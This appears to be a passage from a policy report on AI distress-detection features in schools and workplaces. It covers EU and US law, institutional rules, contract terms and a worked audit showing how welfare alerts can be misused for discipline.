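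The compatibility test's main weakness is that organisations apply it themselves, and often nobody checks the result. Funta and Kohlenz observe in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that businesses rarely collect customer data explicitly to train models, but often want to reuse it that way.

Regulators sometimes intervene. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken several key GDPR principles by using AI to recognise the emotions of employees and customers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* reports that the authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings and said that the bank had to weigh employees' interests separately because they were in a subordinate position.

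In May 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) reports the authority's findings that Luka had no proper legal basis for using people's data and didn't clearly tell them why it used the data or who received it. The authority also criticised the safeguards for psychological information. It had first raised concerns in February 2023, and people confided in Replika for more than two years between then and the fine. These cases are evidence that the law can stop or punish a practice, but in both of them the company had already used the data.

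### The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* leave little room for a vendor to claim the exception for software that listens to employees' voices for signs of depression, whether as a medical tool or as a safety measure to prevent suicides. "Medical" covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices, and "safety" covers the protection of life and health. General monitoring of stress or wellbeing fits neither, and the Commission gives a system for detecting burnout or depression as an example of what remains banned.

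The guidelines aren't binding, and courts have the final say. They also leave open the difficult case of a system that would protect life by detecting only an immediate danger of suicide. An employer that wanted one would still have to show that it was strictly necessary, that nothing less intrusive would work, and that it had limited how long the system ran and whom it covered. The Commission suggests first getting a written expert opinion on the particular use. Employers must also consult workers or their representatives where employment law requires it.

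The table applies the guidelines to several uses.

| Use at work or in education | Position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks employees' anger through webcams and voice | Banned |
| Software infers a student's anxiety from how she types | Banned |
| An employee practises with emotion recognition, and the results never reach HR or affect the job | Allowed |
| A device detects dangerous stress in someone handling hazardous chemicals | Allowed, but the employer may not use the data to judge performance |
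| A camera detects a driver's fatigue | Outside the ban, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Software infers distress from the words someone writes | Outside the ban |

The last row matters most for AI assistants. The Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, which includes faces, voices, movements and typing rhythm but not the content of a text. If Dana types that she does not want to wake up tomorrow, the university's detector falls outside the ban. If she says it aloud and the software analyses her tone of voice, the ban may apply. This distinction makes little sense from her point of view, because her words probably reveal more than her voice. The GDPR still covers both cases.

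The Future of Privacy Forum points out that it is also unclear whether the ban covers a meeting transcription tool that can infer emotions as a secondary function, or a tool that infers someone's intentions, which could include suicidal ones. A buyer should therefore ask for a list of everything the product can infer, including functions that are switched off.

For systems that do fit the exception, the Commission rules out using the data for any other purpose, which is unusually direct protection against a new consequence. But an amendment in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's wider duties for such high-risk systems in uses including employment and education, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, says the delay is 16 months, to December 2027, and that the amendment didn't roll back any rule already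 in force.

### Limiting what trained models are for

Purpose limitation covers personal data, but a detector trained on that data can outlast it. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a university hospital where psychiatric patients volunteer voice recordings for research. The researchers train a model to predict depression from speech, then sell it to an insurance company, which uses it on people who call its hotline.

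If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR doesn't restrict the sale. It does apply when the insurer assesses a caller, but the caller may have to consent to get insurance. The researchers could also share the anonymised recordings, and the insurer could train its own model on them. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite the UK Biobank, a large store of health data for research, which shared anonymised datasets with insurance providers. heise online's *AI models*, an article about their research, also describes a company that offers software to recognise depressed job applicants by their voices. The AI Act's ban now covers recruitment, but not insurance.

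Under one proposal, developers could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone who trains a model would have to prove what those purposes were, even if the data was anonymous. Developers would register models with a high risk of harmful reuse with a supervisory authority. The University of Oxford describes plans to work out the details, including a tiered registration system and a link to the AI Act's database.

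Some scholars argue that purpose limitation is incompatible with research on large datasets, which often produces unexpected findings. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that their rule would help research by protecting against abuse of the results. This is plausible because patients may be more willing to volunteer recordings if no insurer can use the model.

A harder problem is that reuse no longer requires a specialised model. An employer can paste an employee's messages into a general assistant, which has no single purpose to enforce, and ask whether she seems depressed. The proposal would work better for dedicated detectors, especially those trained on patients' or students' records. The proposal isn't law, but a buyer can get part of the same protection through a contract in which the operator agrees not to train models on the institution's flags, or to use any model trained on them only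 for offering help.

### American laws that require detection

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a law on companion chatbots, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it may also cover some general assistants and tutors. It requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, refer users who express them to crisis services, and use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

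New York's law similarly requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm and refer the user to help (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). Oregon and Washington passed laws in March 2026 that take effect in January 2027. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) compares them with California's.

| Law | Main duties after a user expresses distress | Limit on reusing the result |
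|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Refer the user; report the yearly number of referrals from July 2027 | No personal information in the report |
| New York | Refer the user | No section on data use |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Refer the user; intervene further if the distress continues; publish the number of referrals | No personal information in the report |
| Washington HB 2225 | Refer the user; publish the number of referrals | None in the safety protocol |

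These laws require operators to respond inside the conversation and don't require them to alert anyone outside it. But these provisions do little to stop an operator from storing the flags, showing them to an employer or selling them. California's ban on personal information covers only operators' reports to the state.

Other laws fill part of this gap. SB 243 leaves operators' other legal duties in place, and Hanson notes that Washington and Connecticut heavily restrict the processing of inferred health data. A buyer should ask which privacy law protects the flags and whether it applies to students or employees, since protection may depend on the state and the type of institution.

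By mid-2026, about a dozen states had companion chatbot laws, all with crisis protocols. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover harm to others or imminent violence, while Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders. These four states wrote the additional detection targets into statute. Oregon's duty to intervene further is less clear because, as Gluck notes, the legislature didn't define it. An operator might decide that it has to take a more active role, and if it contacts somebody, that person will receive information about the user even though the law doesn't name a recipient.

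California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, report that operators must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. The second option needs less data but restricts adults too. The state also limited chatbot sessions as part of a set of child-safety laws (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*), and a time limit can protect a child without analysing what she writes.

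Many institutions fall outside the detection laws. Oregon excludes software that operates solely to support education or the care of patients and residents. Washington excludes narrow educational tools and defines a user as someone who uses the chatbot for personal purposes, which may leave out employees. An institution outside these laws has no duty under them to detect distress, so it can't cite them to defend monitoring.

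California also dropped the provision of SB 243 that would have helped auditors most, a requirement that operators submit to regular independent audits and publish a summary. The earlier version, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, would also have made operators report how often they detected suicidal ideation. The final law requires them to count only referrals, so the reports due from 2027 won't show how many flags were wrong or what else anyone did with them.

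### Rules for the institution

The institution's rules should start with a written list of permitted uses for alerts. Each entry should state who may use an alert, what they may do with it and when their permission ends. Dana's university could have adopted such a list.

| Who | Permitted use | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Duty counsellor | Contact the student and offer help | When the student declines or her case closes |
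| Counselling manager | Check that no alert went unanswered | 30 days after the alert |
| Emergency services | Protect someone in immediate danger | When the emergency ends |
| Auditor | Check what the others did | When the audit closes |

The residence office isn't on the list, so copying alerts to it over the winter holiday would have broken the rules. Following the rules would have left nobody to read the alerts, but the university could have paid for a counsellor on call or told students that nobody would respond until January.

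People under pressure will stretch the wording of a list of permitted uses, even though the list logically excludes everything else. A deputy head might argue that suspending a student is a way to get her help. The rules should therefore ban the most likely misuses by name: discipline, reviews of fitness to study or work, grades, promotion, housing decisions, insurance and advertising. They should also say what happens to a decision that relied on a banned use. The best remedy is to cancel the decision and have someone who hasn't seen the alert reconsider the matter, because otherwise a manager could break the rule and keep the result.

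This remedy could make it harder for a school to punish serious bullying that an alert reveals. The school can still investigate the bullying from other evidence, such as what the victim or witnesses say. It should also have a narrow emergency exception for danger to life.

#### Approving a new use

The institution will sometimes have good reasons to change the list, but a committee should have to approve any new recipient, target, consequence, group of people or holder of the data before the change begins. The committee should be able to reject changes, and the people observed should choose at least half of its members. One student on a committee with nine managers could object to a change but couldn't block it.

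Elected students may not know what it is like to be flagged, so the committee should also hear from people who have been. It can collect their accounts anonymously, since joining the committee as "the flagged student" would reveal the information the rules are meant to protect.

Whoever proposes a new use for the messages should compare it with the original purpose and explain why a less intrusive option wouldn't be enough. If the committee agrees, the new use should apply only to messages people write after hearing about it. Dana confided in the assistant under the old rules, so a vote two years later shouldn't change what others may do with her messages.

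#### Notice, appeal and expiry

The notice should state who receives an alert and the worst consequence it can have. "We may share information to keep you safe" does neither. A better version for Dana's university would be: "If the assistant thinks you may be at risk of self-harm, a counsellor will read the message and may phone you. No one will use the alert in a disciplinary case or a review of your studies." The university should repeat the notice at the start of each year and whenever the recipients or the worst consequence changes.

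Appeals should go to someone who neither received the alert nor made the decision. The person appealing should see the message, the flag and the reason for any action. If the appeal succeeds, the institution should correct its own record, reverse any action it took and tell every recipient that the alert was wrong.

Finally, permission to run the feature should expire after a year. The committee can renew it after reading an audit; otherwise the feature switches off. This leaves the work to those who want to keep the feature. Without an expiry date, students who object would have to persuade a busy institution to reopen a settled question. The operator's contract should end or allow cancellation on the same date, since a committee will be reluctant to reject a product the university must still pay for.

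Writing rules doesn't ensure that anyone adopts or follows them. Reporters found no signed copy of the protest policy for the University of North Texas, and the student journalists in Lawrence say they never got their exemption. In both places, someone could have checked within a day whether the rule was in force.

### What the contract should add

The institution's rules bind the vendor only if the contract includes them. In the EU, a vendor that handles personal data on a school's behalf generally needs a written contract and may act only on the school's instructions. Elsewhere, the school may have to negotiate these terms, which are the most useful ones for an audit.

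- The operator may not change what the feature looks for, who gets alerts or how it uses flags without written approval. It gives 60 days' notice of any proposed change, and silence counts as refusal.
- Subcontractors and affiliates accept the same limits.
- The operator supplies quarterly counts of flags, dismissals and alerts, broken down by category, with the dates of every change to the software or settings.
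- The institution can export the access logs and run tests with invented accounts. Without this term, an operator could treat the tests as a violation of its rules and close the accounts.
- The institution can switch off the welfare feature and keep the rest of the assistant. Otherwise a school that finds misuse may have to choose between tolerating it and taking a study tool away from everyone.
- If the operator breaks these terms, the institution can leave without a fee and get a refund for the unused period.

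A student usually can't enforce a contract between her school and an operator. The school should therefore repeat the contract's limits as promises to students in its own code, so that she can cite them in an appeal.

### The audit, step by step

The auditor shouldn't report to anyone who receives alerts or chose the product. A small school could exchange auditors with a neighbouring one. The first audit should happen about three months after launch, when there are few cases to check and habits are still easy to change. Later audits should happen once a year before the permission expires.

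The auditor first compares the current settings with the purpose the school originally announced, the list of permitted uses and the oldest version of the data path, and notes every difference. She then asks for two years of figures.

In a hypothetical case, a school gives its students an assistant that detects distress. The school tells families that a counsellor will follow up on alerts.

| | First year | Second year |
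|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 400 | 600 |
| Cases that reached a counsellor | 60 (15%) | 60 (10%) |
| Cases that reached discipline | 20 (5%) | 90 (15%) |

#### Compare the counts

The feature produced 50% more alerts in the second year, which the school might present as a success, but none of the increase led to more counselling. In the first year, three cases reached a counsellor for every one that reached discipline. In the second year, the ratio was two to three.

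If the share going to discipline had stayed at 5%, the auditor would expect about 30 such cases in the second year, and chance alone would usually produce between 20 and 40. Ninety is far above that range. The counts suggest that staff have started using a welfare feature for discipline, which would add a new consequence and perhaps a new recipient. They don't prove it, because they don't show why anyone opened a discipline case.

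#### Rule out innocent explanations

Each of the following could explain part of the pattern, and the auditor can check all of them in the school's records.

- More students used the assistant. If the number of users rose from 2,000 to 3,000, the alert rate didn't change. This would explain the 600 alerts but not the larger share that reached discipline.
- The counsellors were full. Exactly 60 cases in both years may mean that 60 is all they can take. Waiting lists and staff rotas would show this.
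- The school changed how it keeps records. If the discipline office only began noting alerts in the second year, the first year's 20 is too low. The auditor can match dates and names in both years herself.
- One incident produced many cases. A single fight could send 30 students to the discipline office, so she should count incidents as well as cases.
- The school openly added threats or bullying to what the software looks for. She should separate those alerts from distress alerts and check who approved the addition.
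- The discipline cases began elsewhere. A teacher may have reported a student before the software flagged him, in which case the alert didn't cause anything.

Misuse can have an innocent cause. If the counsellors were fully booked, someone may have sent the remaining alerts to a deputy head because he had time to read them. He also handled discipline, so he treated the alerts as disciplinary matters, and the school punished distressed students without anyone intending it.

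#### Trace individual cases

There are only 90 discipline files, so the auditor should read them all. She traces each decision back to the first event that prompted it and compares the file with the log of who opened the alert. Starting from the decisions also catches alerts that someone forwarded as a screenshot, which the log would miss.

Suppose 14 cases began with a teacher's report before any alert, and 16 came from one fight that staff had witnessed. The other 60 began after the deputy head opened a distress alert. The school then has an innocent explanation for 30 of the 90 cases, and it broke its promise to families in the rest.

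She should also check alerts that seem to have led nowhere. There were 450 of these in the second year, assuming no case reached both a counsellor and discipline. She could pick 50 at random and ask what happened to each. Finding no misuse among them would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the rate across all 450 could still be about 6%, or some 25 alerts.

Finally, she sends a few test messages from invented accounts, with the head teacher's knowledge but not the recipients', and sees who responds and how. She also talks to counsellors, discipline staff and students separately. A student may know that a friend got into trouble over a message long before it appears in any report.

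#### Decide whether to stop

The school should write its rules for pausing or ending the feature before launch, when no one has a past decision to defend. It should pause alerts at once if it can't find out who receives them, or can't immediately cut off someone who has used them for a banned purpose. It should also pause any new target that the operator added without approval. If the same misuse returns after the school has corrected it, the feature should end.

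In the example, the school should remove the deputy head's access that day. It should suspend any unfinished punishments in the 60 cases, tell the students and their families what happened, and have someone else reconsider each decision. The feature can keep running only if the school can get every alert to a counsellor with time to act on it. With 600 alerts and counsellors who see 60 cases a year, that seems unlikely, so the school should probably pause the alerts until it hires more staff or narrows what triggers them.

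Pausing the feature may also keep some students from getting help. Sixty students reached a counsellor through it in the second year, and some might not have asked for help themselves. Before the pause, the counsellors should contact students with open cases. During the pause, the assistant can still offer a helpline and ask whether a student is safe, but it should make clear that nobody at the school will see the answer. The committee should approve the restart as if the feature were new.

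If the number of discipline cases linked to alerts then falls to zero, staff may have stopped misusing the alerts, or they may have learned to leave them out of the files. To check, the auditor can look for discipline cases that began within a few days of an alert about the same student and ask what else prompted them. If the files keep describing a "routine check" the morning after an alert, someone is probably still reading the alerts.
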